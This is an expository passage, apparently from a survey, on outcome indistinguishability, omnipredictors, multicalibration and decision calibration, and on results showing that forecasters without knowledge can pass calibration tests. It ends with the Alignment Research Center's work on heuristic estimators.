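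Dwork and colleagues conclude that for any Nature, and any class of tests computed by circuits of size $s$, there is a predictor of size $O(s/\varepsilon^2)$ (at most a constant times $s/\varepsilon^2$) that satisfies sample-access OI. With tests of 1,000 gates and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, 25 updates would add about 75,000 gates. Nature's $p^*$ might need $10^{30}$ gates, but this doesn't affect the bound, because neither the number of updates nor the number of gates each one adds depends on the size of $p^*$.

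The theorem assumes that $s$ is at least the number of bits in a case's description, and it applies only when distinguishers' only access to the predictor is its output on the sampled case. The predictor has already computed that output, so it can be wired into the next distinguisher. But a distinguisher that queries other cases needs a fresh copy of the predictor for each query, and the copies multiply with every update. The theorem also proves only that a small predictor exists. Finding one requires finding a successful distinguisher in each round, which may be a hard search problem.

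### One predictor for many loss functions

Gopalan, Kalai and colleagues (2021), in *Omnipredictors*, ask what users gain from such a predictor. People usually train a prediction program to minimise one loss function, a formula for how bad each action is under each outcome. But the same prediction may inform several decisions. The probability that someone has an infectious disease matters both to whether they should go for a stroll and to whether they should work in a nursing home, where a mistake would do far more harm. Some decisions may concern treatments invented after the program was trained.

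One trained classifier can't always serve two users who act at different probability thresholds. In an example from Gopalan and colleagues, each case has two measurements, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and its probability of a yes is $x_1/(x_1+x_2)$. A user who should act when the probability exceeds 1/2 needs the rule "act if $x_1 > x_2$". A user who should act only above 9/10 needs "act if $x_1 > 9x_2$". The boundaries are lines with different slopes, so knowing which side of one line a case falls on isn't always enough to determine which side of the other it falls on.

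Gopalan and colleagues define an omnipredictor to deal with this. Let $\mathcal{L}$ be a class of loss functions and $\mathcal{C}$ a class of rules that map each case to an action. Write $\ell(t, y)$ for the loss from taking action $t$ when the outcome is $y$. A predictor $p$ is an omnipredictor with error $\delta$ if for every $\ell$ in $\mathcal{L}$ there is a function $k$, from predictions to actions, such that

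$$E[\ell(k(p(i)), y^*)] \le \min_{c \in \mathcal{C}} E[\ell(c(i), y^*)] + \delta$$

The predictor on the left stays the same for every loss, although the best rule $c$ on the right can differ. In these results, $k$ is essentially what someone would do if they treated the predictions as true probabilities, so a new user needs no new data.

Suppose a bank and a games studio both use the evaluator that gives 0.4 to long programs and 0.8 to short ones. Releasing a faulty program costs either firm 1, and releasing a correct one costs nothing. They can also have a programmer check and repair a program first, which costs the bank 0.3 and the studio 0.7. The bank should release a program when its risk of being faulty is below 0.3, so it releases the short programs and checks the long ones. Its average cost is $0.5 \times 0.2 + 0.5 \times 0.3 = 0.25$. The studio should release a program when the risk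 is below 0.7, so it releases all of them, at an average cost of 0.4. Neither could do better with any other rule based on length.

The evaluator that gives 0.6 to every program would serve the bank worse. It is calibrated, but it puts every program's risk at 0.4, so the bank would check them all at a cost of 0.3. The studio would still release everything and lose nothing.

### What multicalibration gives, and where it fails

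Gopalan and colleagues prove that multicalibration, which they define using covariance, is enough for omniprediction under a large class of losses. Among the cases that share a prediction, the actions prescribed by a rule $c$ should be almost uncorrelated with the outcome, with a covariance of at most $\alpha$ on average over the predictions. Each prediction should also equal the true rate of yes outcomes among its cases. The predictor is then an omnipredictor with error $2\alpha B$ for every loss that is convex and changes by at most $B$ when the action changes by 1. (A loss is convex if the loss from an average of two actions is never more than the average of their losses.) For absolute error, $B$ is 1, so $\alpha = 0.01$ gives an error of 0.02. For squared error, $B$ is 2, so the same $\alpha$ gives 0.04. The theorem also covers losses that meet the condition only over a limited range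 of actions, such as the exponential loss, with a small extra error.

The proof starts with any rule $c$ and replaces its actions, among cases with the same prediction, with their average. Because the loss is convex, averaging can raise it only through a link between the action and the outcome, and multicalibration makes that link weak. The replacement therefore raises the loss by at most $2\alpha B$. The new rule takes a single action for each prediction, and $k(p)$ is the best such rule.

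The guarantee extends to weighted sums of rules in $\mathcal{C}$, with the error multiplied by the total weight. It also extends to users who care about only one group if the predictor is multicalibrated for the rules restricted to that group, but the error grows as the group gets smaller. Finding such a predictor requires a learner for $\mathcal{C}$ that can beat chance. For example, if some rule in $\mathcal{C}$ is right on 70% of cases, the learner has to find one that is right on 51%.

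Users can do better than the best rule in $\mathcal{C}$. Gopalan and colleagues describe cases with two bits, where the outcome is almost always yes if the first bit is 0 and the second is 1, and almost always no otherwise. The best classifier that uses a single bit, or a weighted sum of the two, is wrong a quarter of the time. But any predictor multicalibrated for the two single-bit rules is almost never wrong.

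They also give an example that the theorem doesn't cover. Each case consists of three random bits, and the outcome is yes when an even number of them are 1. Let $\mathcal{C}$ contain every weighted sum of the bits. No single bit is correlated with the outcome, so no weighted sum is either, and the predictor that always outputs 1/2 is perfectly multicalibrated. A user who acts on it will be wrong half the time. Yet the rule "predict yes if at least two bits are 1" is right in six of the eight possible cases. This rule compares a weighted sum with a threshold, so it isn't in $\mathcal{C}$. A user whose loss function applies the threshold itself has the same problem, because such a loss isn't convex.

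### Loss OI

In 2022, Gopalan, Hu, Kim, Reingold and Wieder showed how to drop the convexity condition and use less than multicalibration, with a method they called loss OI. *Near-Optimal Algorithms for Omniprediction* (2025) describes it as a general recipe for making omnipredictors from calibration and multiaccuracy. Dwork, Lin and colleagues give a three-line version of the proof.

Let the losses lie between 0 and 1, let $\tilde{y}$ be an outcome simulated from the predictor, and let $k(p)$ be the action with the lowest expected loss if $p$ were the true probability. If calibration and multiaccuracy hold exactly, then for any rule $c$ in $\mathcal{C}$,

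$$\begin{aligned} E[\ell(k(p(i)), y^*)] &= E[\ell(k(p(i)), \tilde{y})] \\ &\le E[\ell(c(i), \tilde{y})] \\ &= E[\ell(c(i), y^*)] \end{aligned}$$

The top line follows from calibration, because the loss from acting on the prediction depends only on the prediction and the outcome, and calibration makes that pair look the same whether the outcome is real or simulated. The middle line holds because $k$ gives the best action for simulated outcomes in every case. The bottom line follows from multiaccuracy, because the loss from following $c$ depends only on $c$'s action and the outcome. If calibration holds to within $\varepsilon_1$ and multiaccuracy to within $\varepsilon_2$, the predictor is an omnipredictor with error $\varepsilon_1 + \varepsilon_2$.

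This is consistent with the three-bit example because the proof requires multiaccuracy on the groups of cases for which $c$ prescribes each action. In that example, one weighted sum counts the 1s. Among cases with exactly two 1s, the outcome is always yes but the predictor predicts 1/2, so it fails the requirement. The proof avoids assuming convexity by adding these groups to the list, so serving users with nonconvex losses requires running more tests.

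The proof also assumes that the loss depends only on the action and the outcome. The loss may depend on facts about the program as well, since a faulty program may do more damage in a hospital than in a game. Dwork, Lin and colleagues extend the result to such losses, but the predictor must be multicalibrated with respect to those facts and multiaccurate on combinations of them with the rules' actions.

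Later work has made omnipredictors more efficient and more general. *Sample-Efficient Omniprediction for Proper Losses* (2025) notes that multicalibration is strictly harder to achieve than omniprediction, and it gives a direct algorithm for proper losses, meaning those a forecaster minimises by predicting the true probabilities. Some earlier methods produced randomised predictors, which can give the same case different numbers on different occasions, so an evaluator could give identical work two different scores. *Optimal Deterministic Multicalibration and Omniprediction* (2026) constructs a deterministic predictor that passes the OI tests for omniprediction, and proves that the construction's use of data is optimal.

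Progress has been similar where cases arrive one at a time. According to *Omniprediction for All Mixable Proper Losses and Beyond* (2026), recent algorithms keep the total excess loss over $T$ cases to about $\sqrt{T \log(|\mathcal{C}||\mathcal{L}|)}$ for a class of rules $\mathcal{C}$ and any finite class of bounded losses $\mathcal{L}$. With 1,000 rules, 1,000 losses and a million cases, that is roughly 0.004 per case, ignoring constants and smaller factors. For outcomes with more than two values, *An Efficient Black-Box Reduction from Online Learning to Multicalibration* (2026) obtains omnipredictors that can be computed efficiently whenever the matching online learning problem can be solved efficiently.

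### Decision calibration

Omniprediction compares a user's losses with those of other rules. A user may also want to know beforehand what the losses will be. Zhao and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrating Predictions to Decisions*, turn this into a condition called decision calibration. For every loss function $\ell$ in a class $\mathcal{L}$ and every rule $k$ in a class $\mathcal{K}$ that maps predictions to actions, it requires

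$$E[\ell(k(p(i)), y^*)] = E[\ell(k(p(i)), \tilde{y})]$$

The user can calculate the right-hand side before any outcomes are known. Because the two sides agree for every rule in $\mathcal{K}$, the rule with the lowest calculated loss also has the lowest loss in practice, and a user cannot do better by switching to a rule designed for a different loss function. Zhao and colleagues suggest that forecasters advertise the class $\mathcal{L}$ so that users can check whether it contains their loss.

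Decision calibration adds little for yes-or-no outcomes. *Three Types of Calibration with Properties and their Semantic and Formal Relationships* (2025) shows that it is equivalent to ordinary calibration when the losses put one penalty on false alarms and another on misses. It helps when there are many possible outcomes. A program that divides its probability among ten diagnoses in steps of a tenth has 92,378 possible predictions, and checking full calibration means checking each one that it uses. If a doctor has only three treatments available, decision calibration pools all the predictions that lead to the same treatment. *Dimension-Free Decision Calibration for Nonlinear Loss Functions* (2025) extends the approach to losses that aren't linear in the quantities predicted.

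Decision calibration doesn't protect users from a predictor that ignores useful facts. The evaluator that gives 0.6 to every program satisfies decision calibration. The bank expects to pay 0.3 per program and does, even though a rule based on length would reduce this to 0.25. The rules in $\mathcal{K}$ use only the prediction, whereas those in the definition of an omnipredictor can use the case itself.

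Predictors are rarely calibrated exactly, so users also need to know how much they can lose by trusting one that is slightly off. Gopalan and Hu measure this by the calibration decision loss, which is the most that any user with payoffs between 0 and 1 can lose by taking the predictions at face value instead of turning them into actions in the best possible way. For example, after its single update at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the evaluator gave 0.4 to long programs and 0.6 to short ones. The bank would put the risk of a short program at 0.4 and check it at a cost of 0.3, although releasing it would cost only 0.2 on average. Over all programs, the bank loses an average of 0.05 by taking the predictions at face value. A user who acts near a threshold can therefore lose something even when the predictor has passed its audit, and the remedy is a smaller $\varepsilon$.

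### A wrong model that passes inspection

If the bank knew $p^*$, it would check only the 400 faulty programs, and its average loss would be 0.12 instead of 0.25. An omnipredictor doesn't have to achieve this lower loss, because it only needs to do as well as the rules in $\mathcal{C}$, and no rule based on length can separate the long programs that work from those that don't. So the model serves users as well as the truth would only if they couldn't have found a better rule than those in $\mathcal{C}$ themselves. A competitor that can run the programs could achieve an average loss 0.13 lower than the bank's.

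*Multigroup Fairness and Omniprediction* (2026) shows that moving an omnipredictor towards $p^*$ preserves its guarantee, so users keep that guarantee if someone improves the predictor later. But the algorithm stops updating the predictor once no test in the class has an advantage above $\varepsilon$. In the earlier example of two halves that no small circuit can tell apart, it makes no updates. The predictor can be simple when Nature is complicated only because the algorithm doesn't have to correct its remaining difference from $p^*$.

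Dwork and colleagues acknowledge that the simple random model is incorrect, however well it withstands inspection. They conclude that trying to recover Nature's true laws from observations is futile, because no efficient analyst could show that the model is false.

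## The objection that a forecaster can pass every test without knowledge

Dwork and colleagues' predictor learns something about Nature, because each update moves it closer to $p^*$. In sequential forecasting, there may be no $p^*$ to get closer to. A forecaster announces a probability of rain for the next day, sees whether it rains, and repeats this every day. The weather can follow any pattern, and can even depend on past forecasts, rather than being drawn from a fixed distribution. Statisticians and economists have proved that a forecaster who knows nothing about the causes of the weather can still pass a very wide range of tests in this setting.

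### Expecting to be calibrated

A Bayesian forecaster starts with probabilities for every possible course of the weather and updates them each day by the rules of probability. Dawid proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* (1982) that such a forecaster is certain that its forecasts will be calibrated in the long run. The result covers any set of days, such as all days with a forecast near 30% or all days that follow a rainy one, as long as each day is selected before its weather is known. Under the forecaster's own probabilities, each day's error (the outcome, written as 1 or 0, minus the forecast) has an average of zero given everything known the day before, so the errors should average out over infinitely many selected days.

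Dawid found this troubling. Real forecasters are rarely well calibrated, but a Bayesian who gives miscalibration a probability of zero can't treat a bad record as a reason to change method. Suppose it rained on only 20% of the days that got a forecast of 30%. Dawid shows that switching to 20% on such days, though it seems sensible, breaks the rules the forecaster started with. Joseph Kadane, in a comment printed with Dawid's paper, replied that those rules are very easy to satisfy. A person who is sure that it will rain on every odd-numbered day and on no even-numbered day satisfies them, and will probably be proved wrong within days.

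The conflict would disappear if some set of starting probabilities were calibrated whatever the weather did. Dawid doubted that one existed, and Oakes proved him right in *Self-Calibrating Priors Do Not Exist* (1985). If the forecaster doesn't randomize, each forecast depends only on the record so far, so the probability of rain can be set according to the forecast. If it is $x + 1/2$ when the forecast $x$ is at most 1/2, and $1 - x$ when $x$ is above 1/2, then no forecast matches how often it rains on the days with that forecast. For example, it rains on about 80% of the days with a forecast of 30%, and on about 30% of the days with a forecast of 70%. Dawid published a simpler version the same year, in which it rains exactly when the forecast is below 1/2.

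### A forecaster who randomizes

In both of these constructions, Nature has to know the forecast before it chooses the weather. In *Asymptotic Calibration*, Foster and Vohra (1998) removed this advantage by letting the forecaster draw each forecast at random. Nature may know the probabilities used in the draw, but it must choose the day's weather without knowing the result. Foster and Vohra proved that a forecaster can then get as close to calibration as desired on every sequence of outcomes.

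Foster and Vohra (2011), in *Calibration*, a survey of the subject, give a short proof that treats forecasting as a game between two players:

1. Fix the number of days, $T$. Nature picks one of the $2^T$ possible sequences of weather. The forecaster picks a rule that turns every possible record into one of the forecasts $0, 1/k, 2/k, \ldots, 1$, and pays a penalty equal to the resulting calibration error. Both players may randomize.
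2. Suppose Nature has to move first and announce the odds with which it will pick each sequence. The forecaster can then calculate the probability of rain given the record so far and announce it, rounded to the nearest multiple of $1/k$. Apart from the rounding, these forecasts are correct, so over many days the penalty is small.
3. By von Neumann's minimax theorem, when one player's loss is the other's gain and both have finitely many options, it makes no difference which of them has to announce their odds first. So the forecaster has a randomized rule, fixed before learning anything about Nature, that keeps the expected penalty just as small against every sequence.

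The forecaster in step 2 knows exactly how Nature behaves, and the forecaster in step 3 knows nothing about it. The minimax theorem guarantees that they do equally well. (In this version Nature can't react to past forecasts, but Foster and Vohra note that the argument is the same if it can.)

Hart (2022), writing up a proof from 1995, shows that $N^3$ days are enough for a calibration error of at most $1/N$. So 1,000 days are enough for an error of 0.1, and a million for an error of 0.01. The 1,000-day figure is roughly what one would expect in step 2. The forecaster has eleven possible forecasts, so if they come up equally often, each covers about 90 days. Chance then moves the frequency of rain by about 0.05, and rounding adds at most another 0.05.

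Calibration alone is easy to achieve, as earlier sections showed, but a forecaster without knowledge might fail a longer list of checks. Foster and Vohra consider weather that repeats the pattern dry, dry, rain, rain forever. A constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated overall and on both the odd and the even days. It fails a check on the days that follow two dry ones, when it always rains.

An ignorant forecaster can still pass when more checks like this one are added. Sandroni, Smorodinsky and Vohra, in *Calibration with Many Checking Rules* (2003), allow any countable list of rules for selecting days, which can include every rule a computer program could apply. They construct one forecasting scheme that is calibrated under every rule on the list, on every sequence. Dwork and colleagues regard this as the counterpart of multicalibration in sequential forecasting.

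The scheme guarantees only that, after enough days, the past forecasts will fit the record under each rule. Foster and Vohra contrast this with a stronger property called merging, under which the forecasts also come to match the true probabilities of future events. Merging would require an uncountable collection of rules, and a forecaster without knowledge can't achieve it.

### Which tests ignorance can pass

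In 2003 Alvaro Sandroni showed that the problem extends beyond calibration to any test that meets two conditions. The test must produce a result after a fixed number of days, and anyone who announces the true probabilities must pass with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$, whatever those probabilities are. For every such test, some randomized forecaster with no knowledge passes with probability at least $1 - \varepsilon$ on every sequence.

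The proof uses the same game, but the forecaster passes or fails instead of incurring a penalty. If Nature had to announce its odds first, the forecaster could adopt them as forecasts, and the test would have to pass them because they are true. Foster and Vohra explain that randomizing gives Nature no extra power, because a lottery over several probability distributions is itself a probability distribution. A minimax theorem then shows that a forecaster can also pass without the announcement.

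A one-day test shows why the conditions make it so hard to catch a forecaster who knows nothing. Suppose the test must pass anyone who announces the true probability of rain 95% of the time. If that probability is 1/2, rain and no rain are both too likely for the test to fail a forecast of 1/2 on either, so anyone can pass by announcing 1/2. A stricter test could fail everyone who doesn't predict the weather with certainty, but it would also fail an expert on a day when the true probability was 1/2. Keeping the test secret doesn't help much either. If an examiner picks at random from several tests that meet the 95% condition, and the forecaster knows the odds of each, the random choice is equivalent to a single test that meets it too.

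Wojciech Olszewski and Sandroni (2008) extended the result to tests with no fixed deadline, under a different condition: if a test fails a forecaster on some day, it must also fail anyone else who made the same forecasts up to that day. An examiner who hears only tomorrow's probability each evening can't run any other kind of test, because the two forecasters' records are identical.

Some tests outside these conditions do defeat ignorant forecasters. Eddie Dekel and Yossi Feinberg (2006) ask the forecaster to give a complete theory at the start, with probabilities for every possible course of the weather, and then compare it with an infinitely long record. They prove that there is such a test that a true theory passes with probability one, but that a forecaster without knowledge fails on uncountably many sequences, however they randomize. The result is limited, because a forecaster can fail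 on uncountably many sequences and still pass on almost all of them by some measures. Still, it shows the value of asking for forecasts about days that never come. An auditor with oracle access to a predictor can do something similar by asking for predictions on cases that never arise.

### How much computing power it takes to pass

Sandroni's theorem proves that some ignorant forecaster can pass, but it doesn't limit how much computation that forecaster needs. Lance Fortnow and Vohra (2009) found a test that runs quickly but that an ignorant forecaster can be sure of passing only if they can solve hard computational problems.

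A test based on factoring shows how this can happen. Suppose the weather on the first 2,000 days spells out, in binary, the product of two large primes, and the weather on the next 1,000 days spells out the smaller prime. The test fails a forecaster only when this happens and the forecasts gave the second stretch, as a whole, a probability below 1%. Someone who announces the true probabilities will fail less than 1% of the time, because only one stretch of weather spells the smaller prime, and they fail only if its true probability was below 1%. But to pass on every sequence, a forecaster would have to give the smaller prime a probability of at least 1% after seeing the product. Anyone could then factor the product by simulating weather from the forecasts until the prime came up, which would take about 100 attempts. If factoring is as hard as it seems, no fast forecaster can pass on every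 sequence without knowing the primes.

Kai-Min Chung, Edward Lui and Rafael Pass (2013) proved that if Nature is a fast algorithm, a fast forecaster with no knowledge can pass every fast test that the true probabilities would reliably pass. This result doesn't apply to the factoring example, because even someone who knew how Nature picks its primes couldn't quickly calculate the probabilities from the public record. Limits on computing power therefore help an examiner only in special cases, such as when the expert knows something that nobody could calculate from the record in a reasonable time.

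### Forecasts that leave nothing to bet on

The minimax proofs show that a suitable forecaster exists but give little idea of what to announce tomorrow. Vladimir Vovk, Akimichi Takemura and Glenn Shafer (2005) gave a direct method, which they called defensive forecasting. They treat a test as a gambler, the sceptic, who bets against the forecasts. Before each forecast, the sceptic announces a stake $S(p)$ for every forecast $p$ that the forecaster might make. A positive stake is a bet on rain and a negative one is a bet against it. If the forecaster then announces $p$ and the outcome is $y$, the sceptic gains

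$$S(p)\,(y - p)$$

If $p$ were the true probability, this bet would be fair, so a sceptic who grows rich has found a fault in the forecasts. The forecasts pass the test if the sceptic never grows rich.

The forecaster sees the stakes before choosing $p$ and picks a $p$ for which $S(p) = 0$, if there is one, so the sceptic gains nothing whether or not it rains. For example, if the stake is $0.3 - p$, the forecaster announces 0.3. If the stake is positive for every $p$, the forecaster announces 1, and the sceptic can't gain because they have bet on rain at a price of 1. If the stake is negative for every $p$, the forecaster announces 0. One of these three options is always available when $S$ is continuous, because a continuous function can't change sign without passing through zero.

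The forecaster here doesn't randomize. This doesn't contradict Oakes, because the sceptic's bets must vary continuously with the forecast. Oakes's Nature and Dawid's simpler one both change behaviour abruptly at 1/2, and a sceptic could exploit them only by switching just as abruptly from betting on rain to betting against it. The continuity requirement is mild, since an instrument with limited precision can't distinguish a forecast of exactly 1/2 from one slightly below it.

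One forecaster can face 1,000 sceptics by treating the average of their stakes as a single stake, which keeps their average capital from rising. If each starts with one dollar and none may go into debt, no sceptic can hold more than 1,000 dollars. Logical induction, which a later section describes, applies a related idea to mathematical statements.

### Defensive Generation

*Defensive Generation*, by Gabriele Farina and Juan Carlos Perdomo (February 2026), develops this method furthest. In each round, Nature chooses a case $x_t$, the learner responds with a probability distribution over outcomes, which it may choose at random, and Nature then reveals the outcome. Nature may be an adversary throughout. The learner must satisfy a version of OI in which a distinguisher's total output on the real outcomes stays close to its expected total on outcomes drawn from the learner's distributions.

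The distinguishers come from a reproducing kernel Hilbert space. The simplest example is the set of all weighted sums of some fixed features of the case and the prediction. Richer spaces contain, for example, every decision tree up to a given depth. Each function $h$ in the space has a norm $\|h\|$, which measures how large its weights are. The error allowed for a test grows with its norm.

For yes-or-no outcomes, the argument is close to the one about the sceptic. Let $\Phi(x_t, p_t)$ be the list of features in round $t$, and let $Z_t$ be the running total of $\Phi(x_t, p_t)(y_t - p_t)$, which records how far the predictions have missed in the direction of each feature. Then

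$$\|Z_t\|^2 = \|Z_{t-1}\|^2 + \|\Phi(x_t, p_t)(y_t - p_t)\|^2 + 2\,S_t(p_t)(y_t - p_t)$$

where $S_t(p) = Z_{t-1} \cdot \Phi(x_t, p)$. The last term is twice the gain of a sceptic who bets that past errors will continue. The learner chooses $p_t$, at random if necessary, so that this gain is at most negligible on average whatever the outcome. If the middle term is never more than $B^2$, the squared total grows by about $B^2$ per round, so after $T$ rounds the total is about $B\sqrt{T}$ at most.

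Farina and Perdomo prove that, for a test built from $h$, the total error over $T$ rounds is at most $\|h\|\sqrt{2D^2GT}$, where $D$ is the greatest distance between two predictions and $G$ bounds the size of the features. With yes-or-no outcomes, $D$ is 1. If $\|h\|$ and $G$ are also 1, the error is at most about 141 over 10,000 rounds, or 0.014 per round. Over a million rounds, the bound falls to 0.0014 per round. No one could hope for a better growth rate, because chance alone would produce a total error of order $\sqrt{T}$ even if the outcomes had come from the learner's distributions.

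When outcomes have many dimensions, the learner can't just look for the point where a stake crosses zero, so Farina and Perdomo find a distribution over predictions that limits the sceptic's expected gain. They use a recent algorithm whose number of steps grows only with the logarithm of the precision required. They describe the running time as near-linear in the number of rounds, but this depends on the tests using a modest number of features. Otherwise, their general bound on the running time for an average error of $\varepsilon$ grows as $1/\varepsilon^4$, while the number of rounds grows as $1/\varepsilon^2$, so the time is roughly the square of the number of rounds. For $\varepsilon = 0.01$, that means $10^8$ steps rather than $10^4$, ignoring other factors.

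They say explicitly that the learner's distributions need not be close to a true one. They put "truth" in quotation marks because with arbitrary data there is no underlying distribution. In one of their examples, the learner predicts the rainfall in all 50 US states each day, and the tests check averages, variances and correlations between states. The learner can pass with a distribution that puts all its probability on a hundred or so exact patterns of rainfall. Real rain will practically never match one of these patterns, so the learner would fail on the first day if the class included a test for an exact match, but it does not.

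### Forecast tests and distinguishers

Dwork and colleagues point out an important difference between a forecast test in Sandroni's sense and a distinguisher. A forecaster should pass a test with as high a probability as possible, whereas a predictor has to match a distinguisher's acceptance rate on real outcomes. Sandroni's forecaster also only has to pass as often as a true forecaster would under whichever possible Nature makes the test hardest to pass, rather than under the actual Nature.

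In the example of 1,000 programs, suppose an algorithm takes a large batch of programs and outcomes, measures the gap between the success rates of long and short programs, and accepts with probability one minus the gap. The real rates are 0.4 and 0.8, so it accepts real outcomes 60% of the time. If the evaluator gives 0.6 to every program, the simulated outcomes have almost no gap, and the algorithm nearly always accepts them. If acceptance counted as passing a test, this crude evaluator would score higher than the true probabilities. But the algorithm's advantage as a distinguisher is the difference between the two acceptance rates, about 0.4, so the evaluator fails.

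This is a good reply to Sandroni's theorem, which doesn't guarantee that an ignorant forecaster can match the real Nature's acceptance rates. But passing still isn't a sign of knowledge, because the learner in *Defensive Generation* has to match acceptance rates and does so whether or not there is anything about Nature to know, though only for its own class of tests and on average over the rounds.

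### What ignorance costs the user

An examiner who wants to hire an expert has good reason to worry about these theorems, because a charlatan who knows the test may do as well as a meteorologist. Passing still takes effort. Foster and Vohra quote the psychologist Philip Tetlock, who found that optimistic pundits gave probabilities of 65% to rosy scenarios that came true only 15% of the time. The worry does not apply in the same way to someone who only wants to act on the forecasts.

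The person deciding whether to carry an umbrella can rely on calibrated forecasts, however the forecaster made them. The same goes for any user whose loss is among the tests, since an earlier section showed how to turn a loss into a test. Foster and Vohra (1997) found a similar result for games. If all players act on calibrated forecasts of each other's moves, their play approaches a correlated equilibrium, a pattern in which no player who knows only their own part has a reason to deviate.

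Calling this forecaster ignorant is also a little misleading. The forecaster starts with no theory of the weather but uses the whole record. If it rains on 90% of days, the forecasts have to move towards 90%. If the tests include days that follow two dry days, the forecasts have to reflect what happened on those days too.

Users can still lose a lot when the list of tests is short. Suppose that dry and rainy days alternate. A constant forecast of 1/2 is calibrated, and the person with the umbrella carries it every day, at an average loss of 0.05. Anyone who noticed the pattern would lose nothing. Foster and Vohra compare the constant forecast with one that alternates between 0.1 and 0.9, which isn't calibrated but is more informative. A user who acts whenever rain is more likely than not would never make a mistake with the second forecast, but would be wrong half the time with the first.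 The loss occurs here because the list doesn't test odd and even days separately, and an expert who aimed only to pass the same tests could cause it too.

A forecaster's ignorance matters more once it stops seeing outcomes. The sequential guarantee requires the forecaster to see each outcome and correct for it. It covers the average over a long record, so it doesn't cover tomorrow's forecast or a short run of important decisions. If Nature's distribution is fixed, a predictor that has passed its tests can keep scoring new cases from that distribution without further feedback. But if Nature is arbitrary, there is no guarantee for an evaluator that keeps scoring bridge designs after people stop checking which bridges hold.

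## The objection that accuracy against a list of predictors is the wrong aim

Mathematicians often estimate quantities whose true values they may never learn. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) give an example in *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators*. Let $N$ be one billion, and consider how many of the 1,000 billion whole numbers just above $e^N$ are prime. About one in a billion numbers of that size is prime, so a good guess is 1,000. Christiano and colleagues are quite confident that the count lies between 500 and 2,000, although proving it might take an impossibly long calculation.

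They wrote the paper for the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety non-profit, and they want a general algorithm for making such guesses. Their hypothetical heuristic estimator, $\mathbb{G}$, takes an expression $Y$ and a set $\Pi$ of arguments about it, and returns a best guess $\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$. An argument can be a proof, a partial calculation or rough reasoning like that about the primes. The estimator uses only the arguments in $\Pi$, so their quality limits the quality of its guess.

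Outcome indistinguishability (OI) requires predictions to pass every test in a class fixed beforehand. A heuristic estimator has to account only for the arguments it is given, and Christiano and colleagues hope that this narrower task will let it handle a much wider range of arguments. Their aim also differs from that of logical induction, an algorithm that Scott Garrabrant and colleagues introduced in 2016. It assigns probabilities to mathematical statements so that no efficient betting strategy can make unlimited profits at limited risk. As proofs come in, it learns which prediction methods to rely on from their track records, whereas ARC wants the estimate to follow from arguments about the quantity itself.

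### Errors that the estimator can't predict

Christiano and colleagues illustrate the behaviour they want with the sum of the sixth decimal digits of $\sqrt{101}, \sqrt{102}, \ldots, \sqrt{120}$. Before anyone calculates a digit, each value from 0 to 9 is equally likely, so the best guess is 4.5 for each digit and $20 \times 4.5 = 90$ for the sum. A proof that the first digit is 5 raises the estimate to $5 + 19 \times 4.5 = 90.5$, and a proof that the second is 4 lowers it back to 90. Once all 20 digits are proved, the estimate equals the true sum, 78.

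The estimate of 90 was 12 too high, but nothing known at the start could have revealed this. Christiano and colleagues think that a good estimator should never be able to predict its own errors, because it should already have corrected any error that it could predict. They state this principle in two ways. The first, iterated estimation, says that for any smaller set of arguments $\Pi'$ contained in $\Pi$,

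$$\mathbb{G}(\mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi) \mid \Pi') = \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi')$$

In the example, an estimator given only the first digit should guess 90.5 for the sum. It should also guess 90.5 for its own estimate after it is given the second digit.

The other property, error orthogonality, says that the estimator's guess for any other quantity $X$ shouldn't help it predict its error on $Y$. Let $\Pi_1$ and $\Pi_2$ be any sets of arguments contained in $\Pi$. Write $e_Y$ for the error $Y - \mathbb{G}(Y \mid \Pi)$, and $g_X$ for the guess $\mathbb{G}(X \mid \Pi_1)$. Error orthogonality then requires that

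$$\mathbb{G}(e_Y\, g_X \mid \Pi_2) = 0$$

If $\Pi$ does not contain $\Pi_2$, the expression can be nonzero. Suppose $X$ is the first digit, and we use an estimator that has this digit as input to assess the guesses of a second estimator that has no input. The first estimator puts the second's error on the sum at $90.5 - 90 = 0.5$, and the second's guess for the digit is 4.5, so the expression equals $0.5 \times 4.5 = 2.25$.

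Both properties are hard to use in a search for a good estimator. An algorithm could satisfy iterated estimation without being good at estimation, by recognising questions about its own future estimates and repeating its current estimate. Because both properties concern the estimator's guesses about its own output, they also don't determine its answer to even the simplest ordinary question.

### Accuracy for a predictor

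Christiano and colleagues therefore try an "objective" version, which replaces the outer guess with a real average. Let $\mathcal{D}$ be a probability distribution over expressions $Y$, and let $X$ be a predictor, which here means any quantity that can be computed from the expression and might help to estimate its value. An estimator $f$ is $X$-accurate if

$$E_{Y \sim \mathcal{D}}[(Y - f(Y))\,X] = 0$$

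This is the same kind of condition as multiaccuracy, from which it takes its name, with predictors in place of groups. In the earlier example of 1,000 programs, let $Y$ be 1 for a correct program and 0 for a faulty one, and let $X$ be 1 for a long program and 0 for a short one. If the evaluator gives every program 0.6, the average is $0.5 \times (0.4 - 0.6) = -0.1$. Its absolute value, 0.1, is the advantage that the distinguisher "long and correct" had against that evaluator.

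A predictor can mark a group, but it can also take any numerical value and can itself be a rough estimate of $Y$. If $X$ is always 1, the condition means that $f$ is right on average. If $X$ is $f$ itself, the condition is called self-accuracy, which follows from calibration but is weaker.

An estimator is $X$-accurate exactly when adding a multiple of $X$ to it can't reduce its mean squared error. The best multiple to add is $E[(Y-f)X]/E[X^2]$, which for the evaluator above is $-0.1/0.5 = -0.2$. This lowers the prediction for long programs from 0.6 to their true rate of 0.4. Linear regression chooses the weighted sum of its predictors that has the lowest mean squared error, so that sum is accurate for every predictor, and it is the only weighted sum of them that is.

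### Products of normal variables

The first case study asks for the expected product of $n$ jointly normal variables with mean zero. These are quantities that follow bell curves and whose relationships are fully described by their covariances. With four variables, and writing $\Sigma_{12}$ for the covariance of the first two, the answer is

$$\Sigma_{12}\Sigma_{34} + \Sigma_{13}\Sigma_{24} + \Sigma_{14}\Sigma_{23}$$

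Each way of dividing the variables into pairs contributes one term. Twenty variables have 654,729,075 such pairings, and a hundred have about $10^{78}$, which is too many to add up.

A natural estimate adds up the terms for only some of the pairings. For example, one can split 20 variables into five blocks of four and allow pairs only within a block. The sum then covers $3^5 = 243$ pairings but is quick to compute, because it is the product of five brackets like the formula above. Christiano and colleagues use such partial sums as predictors and draw each covariance independently from a standard normal distribution. Each partial sum is then right on average and self-accurate.

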